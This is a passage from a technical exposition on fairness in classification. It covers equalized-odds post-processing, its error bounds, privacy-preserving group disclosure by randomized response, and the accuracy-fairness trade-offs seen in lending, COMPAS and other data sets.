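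With squared loss, the best linear score under equalized correlations can be computed from just the best unconstrained linear score and the group, so correcting afterwards has no disadvantage. In the example where the most accurate classifier outputs the group, with ε = 0.05, the best unconstrained linear score is about 0.32X + 0.67A. Subtracting the part that depends on A and rescaling gives 0.8X + 0.1, which is also the best score under the constraint. The correction can recover this score because the unconstrained score gives some weight to X.

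Most practical work keeps equalized odds and changes the algorithm. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) turned constrained training into a series of ordinary weighted classification problems. Mozannar and colleagues describe the method as a repeated game between an auditor and a learner. In each round, the auditor increases the penalties on gaps between groups that are too large, up to a fixed total. The learner then finds the classifier that minimizes error plus penalties.

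The penalties determine how much approving or refusing each past applicant adds to the learner's loss. If too few repayers in one group get approved, approving them adds less to the loss in the next round. After many rounds, the method returns a predictor that picks one of the learner's classifiers at random for each decision. The problem in each round is still hard in theory, but a standard method such as logistic regression usually gives a good approximate answer.

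### Recovering true rates from randomized records

Both steps need each person's group, which a lender may not be allowed to ask for. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of US credit card companies, which cannot ask applicants their race but must show that their decisions do not discriminate. They propose that people disclose their group through randomized response, a survey technique from 1965. Each person reports their true group with a fixed probability π and otherwise reports another group at random, so nobody who sees the report can be sure of the person's group.

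The parameter ε sets the level of privacy by requiring that no report be more than e^ε times as likely from a member of one group as from a member of another. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. With two groups, π = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). If people tell the truth three quarters of the time (π = 3/4), a report of "group 1" is three times as likely from a member of group 1 as from a member of group 0, so ε is log 3, or about 1.1.

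Like mistaken records, this noise makes the base predictor look fairer than it is. In the lending example, 35% of applicants are repayers in group 0 and 15% are repayers in group 1, with true positive rates of 0.8 and 0.7. Suppose each applicant reports their true group with probability 3/4. The true positive rate is then 0.7875 for repayers who report group 0 and 0.74375 for those who report group 1. The gap appears to be about 0.044, less than half its true size of 0.1.

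The lender knows how the noise works, so it can undo the mixing:

| Repayers, as a share of all applicants | Both groups | Reported group 1 | True group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All repayers | 50% | 20% | 15% |
| Approved repayers | 38.5% | 14.875% | 10.5% |

In each row, the reported figure equals 3/4 of the true figure for group 1 plus 1/4 of the true figure for group 0. Solving for group 1's true figure gives 15% in the first row and 10.5% in the second. Dividing the second by the first gives group 1's true positive rate, 0.7. With more groups, the lender solves a system of linear equations in the same way.

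This works only if the base predictor ignores the reported group, so that the noise is independent of its output. Mozannar and colleagues proved that such a predictor satisfies equalized odds exactly for the reported groups if and only if it does so for the true groups. But if it satisfies equalized odds only approximately for the reported groups, the gap between the true groups can be larger, as in the example. Recovering the true gap also magnifies sampling error, so the lender in the example needs about four times as many records to estimate the gap as precisely as it could with the true groups.

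### Correcting with randomized records

A derived predictor uses the reported group, so a lender cannot rely on the ordinary correction applied to the reports. In the lending example, that correction would equalize the rates between the reported groups but leave a gap of 0.074 between the true groups, which the lender's own records would not show.

Mozannar and colleagues change the linear program to prevent this. The lender still chooses an approval probability for each combination of base output and reported group, but the constraints now apply to the true groups, whose members face a mixture of these probabilities. With π = 3/4, a member of group 0 whom the base predictor approves has a 3/4 chance of getting the approval probability for reported group 0 and a 1/4 chance of getting the one for reported group 1. The constraints remain linear, and the program uses the base predictor's recovered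 rates.

In the lending example, the solution leaves decisions for reported group 1 unchanged. For reported group 0, it keeps 72.5% of approvals and reverses 22.5% of refusals. Both true groups then have a false positive rate of about 0.231 and a true positive rate of about 0.669. The error is 0.281, compared with 0.25 when the lender knows the true groups.

This is slightly higher than the 0.28 that Lemma 4 seems to allow. Mozannar and colleagues apply the lemma here, writing its bound as error plus discrimination, on the grounds that their program has the same solution in expectation as the program with true groups. But the lemma assumes that the correction uses the true group. To reproduce the best ordinary correction, the lender would have to keep the base predictor's approvals in reported group 1 with a probability of about 1.08, which is impossible. The following table uses a new calculation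 for the lending example to show how the problem grows as privacy increases.

| Probability of a true report | ε | Apparent discrimination | Error of the best exact correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no privacy | 0.100 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.075 | 0.259 |
| 0.75 | 1.1 | 0.044 | 0.281 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.017 | 0.341 |

At a probability of 0.5, the reports carry no information, and only constant predictions satisfy equalized odds, with an error of 0.5.

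A modified bound does hold for two groups when half of all people have positive labels:

error of the best exact correction ≤ error(h) + disc(h) / (2π − 1).

The derivation starts with the common target from the proof of Lemma 4. Reaching this target using the reported groups may require probabilities below 0 or above 1. Replacing some decisions with a fair coin flip, equally often for everybody, brings these probabilities back into range and keeps the groups' rates equal. The coin flips add at most 2(1 − π)/(2π − 1) times the discrimination to the error, which gives the formula. Without noise, π is 1 and the formula reduces to Lemma 4.

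Privacy therefore raises the error bound in two ways, the first of which appears in the published theorem. Step one constrains the gap between reported groups, which understates the true gap, so the resulting classifier may have more discrimination. Mozannar and colleagues bound this effect with a factor C, which equals e^ε/(e^ε − 1) for two groups. It is 1.5 when ε is 1.1 and 10.5 when ε is 0.1. C does not appear in the bound on step one's error, but it enters the final error bound because the correction has to remove the extra discrimination.

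The correction itself also works with noisy groups, which the published error bound doesn't account for. In the balanced case, accounting for this makes the added error in the bound grow roughly as 1/ε² for strong privacy, compared with 1/ε in the theorem. The theorem's separate guarantee on discrimination does not rely on Lemma 4.

That guarantee again does not depend on the complexity of the model class, but it requires a sample proportional to C⁴/p⁴. Lowering ε from 1.1 to 0.1 multiplies the required sample size by about 2,400. Part of this requirement probably comes from a loose proof, since even without noise it would grow as 1/p⁴, whereas Woodworth and colleagues need a sample that grows only as 1/p.

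Mozannar and colleagues tested the procedure on the Adult income data, which has 48,842 records. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with gender as the protected attribute. They used logistic regression with the reductions method and averaged their results over ten random splits into 75% training and 25% test data. One predictor used all the training data for step one, and the other used half for each step.

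The two-step predictor discriminated less than the predictor from step one alone at every privacy level but was less accurate, though its accuracy improved as privacy weakened. The step-one predictor lost accuracy only when privacy was weak. Under strong privacy, the reported groups looked so similar that the fairness constraint had no effect, so it didn't reduce accuracy. The experiment covers one data set, one kind of model and two groups, so it illustrates the trade-off but doesn't show how large it is in other settings.

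### Missing group records

Some people may disclose their group truthfully while others decline. Mozannar and colleagues adapt the reductions method to this case by letting the learner use all the data while the auditor uses only the records with a known group. The error bound depends on the total number of records, and the discrimination bound depends on the number with a known group. In this respect, randomizing the groups is like having fewer records with known groups.

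The reliability of the measured rates depends on which people disclose their group, as well as on how many do. For equalized odds, the rates are reliable if, among people with the same group and label, disclosure is independent of the prediction. This condition can hold even if defaulters in one group disclose less often than everyone else. But if the true positive rate in a group is 0.7, and 60% of approved repayers disclose their group while only 40% of refused repayers do, the rate measured from the disclosed records would be about 0.78.

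*FairSplit* (2026) suggests that missing group labels do less damage than wrong ones. It trained image classifiers for demographic parity on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The gap in positive predictions between groups was 52.8 points with ordinary training. With the fairness method, it was 21.8 when 10% of the group labels were missing and 28.0 when 30% were missing. Making 10% of the labels wrong gave a gap of 28.3, about as bad as losing 30% of them, and making 30% wrong removed the benefit entirely. The method treated the labels as correct. Randomized response produces wrong labels at a known rate, so a lender can undo their effect.

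### Mistaken and guessed groups

A lender whose group records contain mistakes, like the one Awasthi and colleagues studied, may not know how often the records are wrong. If it doesn't, it cannot use the modified program. The table compares the approaches for the lending example, with a quarter of the records wrong at random.

| Correction | True discrimination | Error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.100 | 0.180 |
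| Ordinary, with recorded groups throughout | 0.074 | 0.206 |
| Ordinary, with true groups only for new applicants | 0.055 | 0.212 |
| Modified program, with recorded groups throughout | 0 | 0.281 |
| Ordinary, with true groups throughout | 0 | 0.250 |

Awasthi and colleagues studied the case in the third row. The mistakes meet their two conditions, so neither gap can widen. The correction removes just under half of the discrimination.

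They also tested a correction based on predicted group membership. They used records of 1,885 people to predict whether each had taken a particular drug in the past decade, with gender as the protected attribute. A second model predicted gender from two personality scores and was wrong 40% of the time. For amphetamines, the correction based on predicted gender reduced the gap in false positive rates from 0.106 to 0.065 and the gap in true positive rates from 0.085 to 0.076. It raised the error from 0.317 to 0.339, while a correction based on true gender raised it to 0.352.

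For cannabis, the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.052 to 0.073. Awasthi and colleagues attribute such exceptions to the small sample, because a correction based on true gender also widened this gap. In a separate test on the Adult data, they introduced errors only into the records of people whom the base predictor had misclassified. This violates the independence condition, and discrimination rose sharply even at moderate levels of error.

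Guesses of group membership are risky because they depend on the same features as the predictions. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a predictor can be independent of the most likely group given the features and still depend on the true group. For example, suppose the features divide people into four equally large types, whose chances of belonging to group 1 are 95%, 55%, 45% and 5%. The best guess assigns the first two types to group 1 and the others to group 0. A lender that approves the first and third types approves half of each guessed group, but 70% of the true group 1 and 30% of the true group 0. Randomized response avoids this problem because its noise is unrelated to the features.

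Guessing people's groups also distorts audits. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that regressions using imputed race instead of recorded race shrink the estimated disparities towards the majority group, even when the imputation is accurate overall. If a lender's discrimination were underestimated in the same way, the bound on the correction's error would look lower than it is. When the group and the outcome are in separate data sets, *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) computes every joint distribution consistent with both, which gives an auditor a range of possible values for a fairness measure without guessing anyone's group.

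### Newer uses of privacy and correction

Training first and correcting afterwards is also used for other fairness criteria. For problems with many classes, *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) trains a model privately and then applies a private correction for demographic parity. Unlike a correction for equalized odds, this correction needs no true labels, because demographic parity does not depend on them.

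*Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (2025) treats the noise as a benefit, whereas Mozannar and colleagues try to undo it. The 2025 paper builds on an earlier experimental finding that training on randomized group attributes can make a classifier fairer without much loss of accuracy. It derives the randomization that minimizes unfairness in the data.

A lender can also train on synthetic data, which replaces real records with artificial ones produced under a privacy guarantee. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) compared methods that act before, during and after training on such data. Those that act after training, called post-processing, reduced the gaps between groups the most. Among them, equalized odds correction was stable across privacy levels, while a variant that also tries to preserve calibration was much less reliable. The paper's explanation for the advantage of post-processing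 is that it works on predictions, which keep some useful signal, and does not have to change the noisy training data.

Noise in the features can do more harm than noise in the group records. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) gives an example in which noise in one group's features does not change the lowest average error that unconstrained rules can achieve, but leaves only rules that ignore the data under equalized odds. This fits the geometry of the correction, in which confining one group to the diagonal confines every other group to it as well.

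LinkedIn uses randomized response in production, but only for measurement. About 6% of its US members have volunteered their race or ethnicity in a survey. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company randomizes these answers over six categories and combines them with estimates based on surnames and locations. Two teams then compute the gaps between groups on encrypted data, and only the totals are decrypted. Reporting the true answer three quarters of the time requires an ε of 2.7 with six categories, compared with 1.1 with two, so six categories give less privacy at the same accuracy.

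Osoba and colleagues decided against keeping a table of randomized answers, because even false labels would create a lasting association between members and races. Mozannar and colleagues' correction needs such a randomized label for each person when a decision is made. A company with LinkedIn's rules could estimate how much its predictor discriminates but could not use this correction to remove the discrimination.

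## What the bound says about trading accuracy for fairness, and what data show

When a lender removes discrimination from a classifier, it usually gives up some accuracy, and it may prefer to stop partway. Its options form a trade-off curve. For each level of discrimination δ between 0 and 1, let

T(δ) = the lowest error of any predictor whose discrimination is at most δ.

These predictors may use every feature and the protected attribute, and they may randomize. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban, 2024) defines the same function for a general measure of disparity. The curve never rises as δ grows, because a looser limit only adds predictors to choose from. T(1) is the lowest error of any classifier, and T(0) is the lowest error of any classifier that satisfies equalized odds. The difference between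 them is the extra error a lender has to accept to satisfy equalized odds, even if it knows the population exactly and uses the best possible method.

### How steep the curve can be

Lemma 4 limits this price. Correcting the most accurate classifier gives a predictor that satisfies equalized odds, and the best fair classifier is at least as accurate as that predictor. Therefore

T(0) ≤ T(1) + disc(most accurate classifier).

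If several classifiers tie for the lowest error, the one that discriminates least gives the tightest limit. A lender whose most accurate classifier has a discrimination of 0.03 can satisfy equalized odds while losing at most three percentage points of accuracy. The smallest increase in error needed to satisfy equalized odds can also be much lower than the increase from a particular correction. In the example where the most accurate classifier outputs the group, correcting it adds 0.45 to the error, but the best classifier that satisfies equalized odds has an error only 0.05 higher than the most accurate one.

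The lemma also limits the slope of the curve, because mixing a predictor with its correction raises the error by at most the amount of discrimination removed. Applied to the best predictor at some level δ, this gives

T(δ′) ≤ T(δ) + (δ − δ′) whenever δ′ is below δ.

Lowering discrimination by one percentage point therefore never has to reduce accuracy by more than one percentage point. We can use this limit to check published results. Suppose a new training method produces one classifier with a discrimination of 0.10 and an error of 0.20, and another with a discrimination of 0.06 and an error of 0.26. Mixing the first classifier with its correction gives a discrimination of 0.06 and an error of at most 0.24, so the second classifier is not the best attainable. If the test set is small, though, the difference may be due to sampling error.

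The check is valid only if the lender can use the protected attribute when it decides. If the lender in the example sees only the base predictor's output, it has to use the same k and r for both groups, and each gap between the groups is multiplied by k − r. The gaps close only when k = r, but then the prediction is independent of the base output and its error is 0.5. The error rises by 0.32 as the discrimination falls by 0.1, a slope of more than three. So if a study's methods don't use the group at decision time, a steep curve may be the best they can do.

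Mixing also makes the curve convex. If a lender uses each of two predictors half the time, its error is the average of their errors and its discrimination is at most the average of theirs. The curve is therefore steepest near zero discrimination, so removing the last bit of discrimination adds the most error. Zeng and colleagues prove this for measures based on a single gap, such as the gap in true positive rates. The mixing argument extends it to measures that take the larger of two gaps.

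### A lender with a trade-off and a lender without one

The base predictor in the lending example has an error of 0.18 and a discrimination of 0.1. Suppose that no classifier is more accurate. Since half of each group would repay, a predictor that satisfies equalized odds has the same error in both groups. No predictor has an error below 0.25 in group 1, so no such predictor has an error below 0.25 overall. The correction achieves an error of 0.25, so requiring equalized odds raises the lowest possible error by exactly 0.07.

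Mixtures of the base predictor and its correction give the rest of the curve, which matches the lower limit that Zhong and Tandon proved:

T(δ) = 0.25 − 0.7δ for δ up to 0.1, and 0.18 after that.

Each point of discrimination removed therefore costs 0.7 points of accuracy.

Suppose instead that the lender has been ignoring applicants' rent payments, and that using them would bring group 1's false and true positive rates to (0.1, 0.8), the same as group 0's. The new classifier has an error of 0.15 and no discrimination, so it improves on the base predictor in both. If no classifier has a lower error, the curve is flat and there is no trade-off. Lemma 4 still holds for the old base predictor.

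The lemma gives only an upper limit on the loss of accuracy, so the loss could be zero. To show that a trade-off exists, we would need a lower limit on the error of every fair classifier and an actual classifier whose error is below that limit.

### Estimated limits for three data sets

Zhong and Tandon estimated such limits for three data sets, with race (white or other) as the protected attribute. COMPAS covers 7,214 defendants, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Law School covers 4,862 applicants, and the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam. Their version of the Adult income data covers 45,222 people. The table gives their estimated upper limits on accuracy.

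| Permitted discrimination | COMPAS | Law School | Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 80.1% | 81.4% | 91.4% |
| 0.05 | 72.3% | 74.3% | 90.9% |
| 0 | 69.5% | 72.4% | 89.0% |

For COMPAS, the two accuracy ceilings differ by more than ten percentage points. Requiring equalized odds may reduce accuracy by more or less than that, because actual classifiers may fall short of each ceiling by a different amount. In particular, the formula for the first row is exact only if the labels are balanced or all the same.

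The estimated ceilings may also be inaccurate. Each depends on the largest difference between true and false positive rates that any classifier can achieve, which Zhong and Tandon estimated by training small neural networks. That estimate is too low if the network is too simple, and can be too high if the network fits noise in the sample.

For COMPAS, the estimates are 0.55 overall but only 0.31 and 0.34 within the two racial groups. These cannot all be right, because a classifier's overall difference between true and false positive rates is a weighted average of the differences within the groups, plus a term for the difference in racial mix between people who reoffend and people who don't. In ProPublica's records, white defendants were about 30% of those who reoffended and 38% of those who did not, so this term adds at most 0.08. If the estimates within groups are correct, the overall difference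 is at most about 0.41. The ceiling on accuracy with no limit on discrimination would then be about 74%, and the apparent loss of accuracy from equalized odds would fall to about four points.

The commercial COMPAS score is right about 65% of the time, which is below the 69.5% accuracy ceiling for classifiers with no discrimination. A fair classifier built from the same data might therefore be more accurate than the score, although the ceiling doesn't guarantee that one exists.

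Zhong and Tandon also trained classifiers with three methods that penalize unfairness during training, and report that the classifiers' accuracy stayed close to the estimated ceilings. The rates at which these ceilings rise with permitted discrimination are all consistent with the one-for-one limit. For example, the COMPAS ceiling rises by 2.8 points as permitted discrimination goes from 0 to 0.05.

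### The exact solution

A lender that knew every applicant's probability of repaying could compute the trade-off curve exactly. Zeng and colleagues derive the best classifier at each level of discrimination from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. The lemma applies because both problems maximize one linear quantity while keeping others within limits.

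Let η be an applicant's probability of repaying. Approving the applicant instead of refusing them changes the expected number of correct predictions by η − (1 − η) = 2η − 1, so a lender that cares only about accuracy approves everyone with η above 1/2. But each approval also raises the group's true or false positive rate. Suppose that the lender attaches a penalty λ to the gap in true positive rates, and let R be the share of all applicants who belong to the applicant's group and would repay. An approval then adds η/R to the true positive rate, in units of one applicant. The lender should approve an applicant from the group with the higher rate if

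2η − 1 > λη/R,

and an applicant from the other group if 2η − 1 > −λη/R.

With the shares from the lending example, R is 0.35 in group 0 and 0.15 in group 1. A penalty of 0.05 raises the cutoff for group 0 from 0.5 to about 0.54 and lowers the cutoff for group 1 to about 0.43. The cutoff moves further for group 1 because that group is smaller, so each member has more effect on its rates. The lender increases the penalty until the gap is within the permitted limit.

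Equalized odds needs a second penalty, for the gap in false positive rates, but the best classifier still has one cutoff per group. This result assumes that no noticeable fraction of applicants have the same value of η. Otherwise, the lender may have to randomize at the cutoff. Zeng and colleagues also derive the best rules for unequal costs and for lenders that cannot use the protected attribute when they decide.

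In problems of this kind, the sum of the penalties equals the slope of the trade-off curve, because it measures how much accuracy the lender would gain if both limits were slightly looser. In Zeng and colleagues' theorem, the penalty on the gap in true positive rates is always below R for the group with the higher rate. At a penalty of R, the rule above would refuse everyone in that group, so a larger penalty would have no further effect. The penalty on the gap in false positive rates is similarly below D, the share of all applicants who are in the group with the lower rate and would default. The same D and R appear in the sharper version of Lemma 4. They add up to at most 1, so the theorem leads to the same slope limit by a different route.

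### Demographic parity and numerical predictions

How much accuracy a classifier loses by being fair depends on the fairness criterion. Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, found the exact trade-off curve for demographic parity with any number of groups and classes. For yes-or-no decisions such as loans, a lender makes the fewest mistakes in a group at a given approval rate by approving the people most likely to repay. The lender then chooses each group's approval rate to minimize total error, while keeping the difference between groups within the permitted gap.

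An argument like the proof of Lemma 4 also gives an upper limit here. A lender can close a gap in approval rates by changing decisions in the smaller group alone, approving or refusing additional people at random until its rate matches the larger group's. Each change adds at most one mistake, so the error rises by at most the smaller group's share times the gap, which is never more than half the gap. The earlier example of a perfect predictor for two equally large groups, in which 70% and 50% would repay, reaches this limit. Closing its gap of 0.2 adds 0.10 to the error, while requiring equalized odds adds none.

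In the lending example, the order is reversed. The base predictor approves 45% of each group, so requiring demographic parity adds no error, while requiring equalized odds adds 0.07 to the error.

Demographic parity adds no error if the probabilities of repaying have the same distribution in every group, because the same cutoff then produces the same approval rate. Xian and colleagues show that equal repayment rates guarantee this only if the labels can be predicted perfectly. Suppose half of each of two equally large groups would repay. In one group, the lender can identify the repayers perfectly, so it approves 50%. In the other, 60% of people have a 70% chance of repaying and 40% have a 20% chance, so it approves 60%. The lender can equalize the rates with the least added error by refusing a tenth of the second group, chosen from the people with a 70% chance of repaying. This adds 0.02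 to the overall error.

A result for numerical predictions resembles Lemma 4 more closely. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) consider a model that predicts students' grades. Their criterion requires that, among students with the same underlying ability, predictions have the same distribution in every group. They define unfairness as the average squared amount by which predictions have to move to meet this requirement. They prove that if the original model is the best possible predictor, making it fair raises the mean squared error by at most the original model's unfairness.

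They also remark that the unfairness of any black-box model limits the excess risk after correction, where excess risk is the mean squared difference from the best possible predictions. This can't be literally true of an inaccurate model. A model that predicts the same grade for everyone has no unfairness, and the correction leaves it unchanged, but its excess risk can be large. The correct version has to include the model's own inaccuracy:

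√(excess risk after correction) ≤ √(excess risk before) + √(unfairness).

As in Lemma 4, a corrected model's inaccuracy is at most the original model's inaccuracy plus a measure of its unfairness. This bound follows from the triangle inequality, since the correction moves predictions by a root mean square distance of √unfairness.

The exact trade-off curve in this setting is much more favourable to partial corrections. The best way to keep a fraction α of the unfairness is to average the original and fair predictions with weights √α and 1 − √α, which adds only (1 − √α)² as much error as removing all of the unfairness. Removing half of it therefore adds less than 9% as much error as removing all of it, whereas in the lending example, removing half of the discrimination adds half as much error as removing all of it.

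Generali Lince and colleagues tested their correction on records of more than 21,000 US law students, predicting first-year grades with race as the protected attribute. The correction reduced unfairness by about 99% and raised the root mean squared error by 5.4%. These figures depend on how one estimates students' ability, which the records do not contain. With a different estimate, the correction reduced unfairness by 80% and raised the error by 0.2%.

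### Lost profit in a study of credit scores

Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 credit scores to measure how much profit fairness would cost a lender. They counted a person as a defaulter if that person fell at least 90 days behind on any account during the following 18 to 24 months. The lender broke even on a group of borrowers if 18% of them defaulted. For each criterion, they found the score cutoffs that would earn the lender the most from Asian, white, Hispanic and black applicants combined.

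| Requirement | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| None (each group has its own cutoff) | 100% |
| Same cutoff for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

A single cutoff for all groups costs the lender almost nothing, but it satisfies none of the three fairness criteria. Equalized odds costs the lender more than twice as much as equal opportunity. Equal opportunity still lets the lender use the score's greater accuracy for white people to avoid lending to white defaulters, but equalized odds does not. Equalized odds also makes the lender more cautious, so people in every group who would not default find it slightly harder to get a loan.

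Losing a fifth of the profit does not mean that accuracy falls by twenty points. If we count each mistaken refusal as a loss of 1, the maximum profit is at most 1 for each applicant who would not default. Giving up 19.8% of the profit therefore costs the lender no more than refusing another 19.8% of these applicants. Far fewer bad loans could cause the same loss, since each costs about four and a half times as much as a mistaken refusal.

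Hardt and colleagues chose default on any account as the outcome because it makes the difference between equalized odds and equal opportunity easier to see. At the usual cutoff for prime loans, 18% of people default on some account, but the chance of default on a particular new loan is about 2%, so the percentages in the table are not forecasts of what a real lender would lose. The ranking of the criteria is more informative, although it too could change with a different score or different costs. Demographic parity has the smaller worst-case loss per point of gap, but it led to the largest loss here.

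### Comparing post-processing with other methods

Many researchers have proposed training methods that are supposed to achieve a better trade-off than post-processing. Cruz and Hardt tested these claims by evaluating thousands of models on several tabular data sets. They found that no method they could feasibly run did better than taking an accurate model and post-processing it. They attribute many earlier contrary findings to two mistakes in how researchers compared methods.

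It is a mistake to compare methods at different levels of discrimination. Suppose a new training method gives the lender in the example a classifier with a discrimination of 0.05 and an error of 0.22. Its error is lower than that of the exact correction, which is 0.25, but higher than that of the half-and-half mixture of the base predictor and its correction, which is 0.215. The mixture also has a discrimination of 0.05, so the new method is worse than post-processing at the same level of discrimination.

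The other mistake is to compare methods that start from different base models. A fairness method that uses boosted trees may beat a post-processed logistic regression simply because the trees predict better. To separate the effect of the base model from that of the fairness method, Cruz and Hardt reverse post-processing, a step they call "unprocessing". They take a model trained under a fairness constraint and choose the cutoffs for each group that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. They can then compare its accuracy without the constraint to that of other models on equal terms.

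Their finding is strong evidence for tabular data, where good models may come close to the true probabilities. But it comes from comparing post-processed scores with other methods, so it does not show that correcting a yes-or-no output would do as well.

*Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification* (Chen, Klochkov and Liu, 2023) describes a correction that can be applied without knowing a person's group. It starts with the most accurate classifier and chooses which of its predictions to reverse. If a prediction is right with probability p, reversing it adds 2p − 1 mistakes on average. That is 0.2 mistakes for a prediction that is 60% likely to be right, and 0.9 for one that is 95% likely to be right.

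The lending example can be recalculated this way. In group 0, about 89% of the people the base predictor approves would repay, so each withdrawn approval adds about 0.78 mistakes on average. About 82% of those it refuses would default, so each reversed refusal adds about 0.64. The correction makes 495 changes of each kind, which again adds 700 mistakes in total.

Chen and colleagues score each person by dividing the effect that reversing their prediction would have on a gap between groups by the mistakes it would add. Equalized odds involves two gaps, so each person gets two scores. The best rule reverses a prediction when a weighted sum of the two scores exceeds a cutoff. If a person's group is unknown, the method estimates its probability from their features.

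They illustrate the rule on synthetic data, first limiting discrimination to 0.15 and then to 0.01. Some predictions that the rule reversed under the looser limit went back to their original values under the stricter one. A lender that gradually tightens its limit may therefore have to undo some earlier reversals as well as making new ones.

On Adult, COMPAS and the CelebA photographs, Chen and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of the other methods they tested, including some that intervene during training. The CelebA result extends the evidence for post-processing beyond tabular data. Since their method doesn't use group membership at decision time, its error could rise by more than the amount of discrimination it removes.

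### Recent comparisons

Pichler, Romanelli and Piantanida (2025), in *Happiness as a Measure of Fairness*, use a linear program to compute the whole trade-off curve for corrections of a given classifier. One of their experiments uses 48,842 synthetic loan applications, about a third of them from women. Men and women are equally likely to be approved, but women ask for $50,000 more on average. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, predicts the lender's decisions with 83.3% accuracy. The best correction that satisfies equalized odds is about 79.5% accurate.

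By Lemma 4, the random forest's discrimination must be at least 0.038, apart from sampling error, because the correction adds 0.038 to the error. The sharper bound raises this minimum to about 0.057, because half of the applications from each sex are approved and D and R therefore add up to at most two thirds.

Pichler and colleagues use the experiment to argue for a different goal. At equalized odds, the average amount lent to men and women differed by about $25,000. Both equalized odds and demographic parity increased this gap. A correction that targeted the gap directly closed it and reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. Pichler and colleagues designed the data to produce this contrast, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often the criteria conflict in real lending. But it shows that a lender can give up accuracy to reach equalized odds and move further from another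 goal that it may care about more.

*CAFP* (Arévalo and Oliva, 2026) tests a simpler adjustment for models that take the protected attribute as an input. The method runs the model twice for each person, once with each value of the attribute, and averages the two predictions. Arévalo and Oliva applied it to logistic regression, random forests and boosted trees on Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. It reduced the average odds difference (the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates) by up to 45%, while accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of the original.

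This improvement loses little accuracy, but even in the best of the nine cases more than half of the gap remained. Averaging removes only the direct influence of the protected attribute, and other features can still act as proxies for it. The small loss of accuracy also can't be compared with the loss from enforcing equalized odds, because the method isn't designed to achieve equalized odds. The slope limit is different for studies that average the two gaps, because the larger gap can be twice the average. In those studies, the error can rise by up to two points for each point of average gap removed.

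Lemma 4 also applies to a language model used as a yes-or-no classifier. Whether to correct such a model depends on the alternatives. In an experiment by Xian, Wan and Zhao, the better choice depended on how many labelled examples were available.

### Measured losses beside the bound

Two of the data sets include all the numbers needed to compare the actual increase in error with the limit in Lemma 4. One is ProPublica's count of black and white defendants. The other is Awasthi and colleagues' prediction of amphetamine use, corrected with each person's true gender. The last column shows the added error divided by the discrimination, which is the most error that the lemma allows the correction to add.

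| | Base error | Discrimination | Corrected error | Added error | Share of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending example | 0.180 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.070 | 70% |
| COMPAS | 0.349 | 0.214 | 0.384 | 0.035 | 16% |
| Amphetamine use | 0.317 | 0.106 | 0.352 | 0.035 | 33% |

Both real results come from limited samples and are approximate, but in both cases the correction cost far less than the lemma allows.

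The added error was about the same in the two real cases, although the COMPAS score discriminated twice as much. The amount of discrimination is therefore a poor estimate of how much error a correction will add. A lender can get a better estimate by solving the linear program.

A small added error can also reflect a weak base predictor. In the COMPAS data, the original score's error is only about 0.117 lower than the error from predicting that nobody will reoffend, and the correction removes about 30% of this advantage.

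## Who bears the added errors, and whether the correction is allowed

An error rate does not show which people the mistakes affect. In the lending example, the best correction under equalized odds adds 700 mistakes per 10,000 applicants, and all 700 concern group 0. Repayers in group 0 now face the same 30% chance of refusal as repayers in group 1, whose chance has not changed.

### Equality by making one group worse off

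In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) use "levelling down" to mean closing a gap between groups by lowering performance for the better-served group without helping anyone else. Their hypothetical example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The hospital can first move Black patients with uncertain low-risk predictions into the high-risk category, which catches more cancers but leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point, moving more patients would cause too many false alarms. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by moving some white patients from high risk to low risk. It would then miss cancers it would otherwise have found, and no Black patient would be better off.

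Methods that maximize accuracy subject to equal rates usually close a gap by raising one group's rate a little and lowering the other's. They do this because changing the least certain predictions loses the least accuracy, and both groups have some. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran Fairlearn's introductory example on the Adult income data with three constraints, and an example from IBM's toolkit on German Credit. Each time, the gap narrowed partly because the better-served group's rate got worse. Researchers can easily miss this because they usually report only the gap, not each group's rate.

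The correction in Lemma 4 is especially open to this criticism, because post-processing cannot bring a group that is worse on both rates up to the other group's level.

Mittelstadt and colleagues propose requiring a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates. Suppose the lender must approve at least 80% of the repayers in each group. It can keep its decisions for group 0 and approve a third of the people in group 1 whom the base predictor refuses. This gives loans to 150 more repayers and 400 more defaulters, so mistakes rise by 250 instead of 700.

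When both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this is also the best correction under equal opportunity. But if a bad loan costs 82/18 times as much as a mistaken refusal, the cheapest way to satisfy equal opportunity is to withdraw one in eight of group 0's approvals and approve nobody new in group 1. A minimum rate of 80% rules out this levelling down, but it adds the equivalent of about 1,670 mistaken refusals per 10,000 applicants to the lender's costs, compared with about 150 for levelling down.

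Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds by pointing to the incentives it creates. A lender that only maximizes profit may not bother to learn which members of a small group would repay, which harms the group. Under equalized odds, the lender loses profit by not knowing this, and unlike the applicants, it can work to find out.

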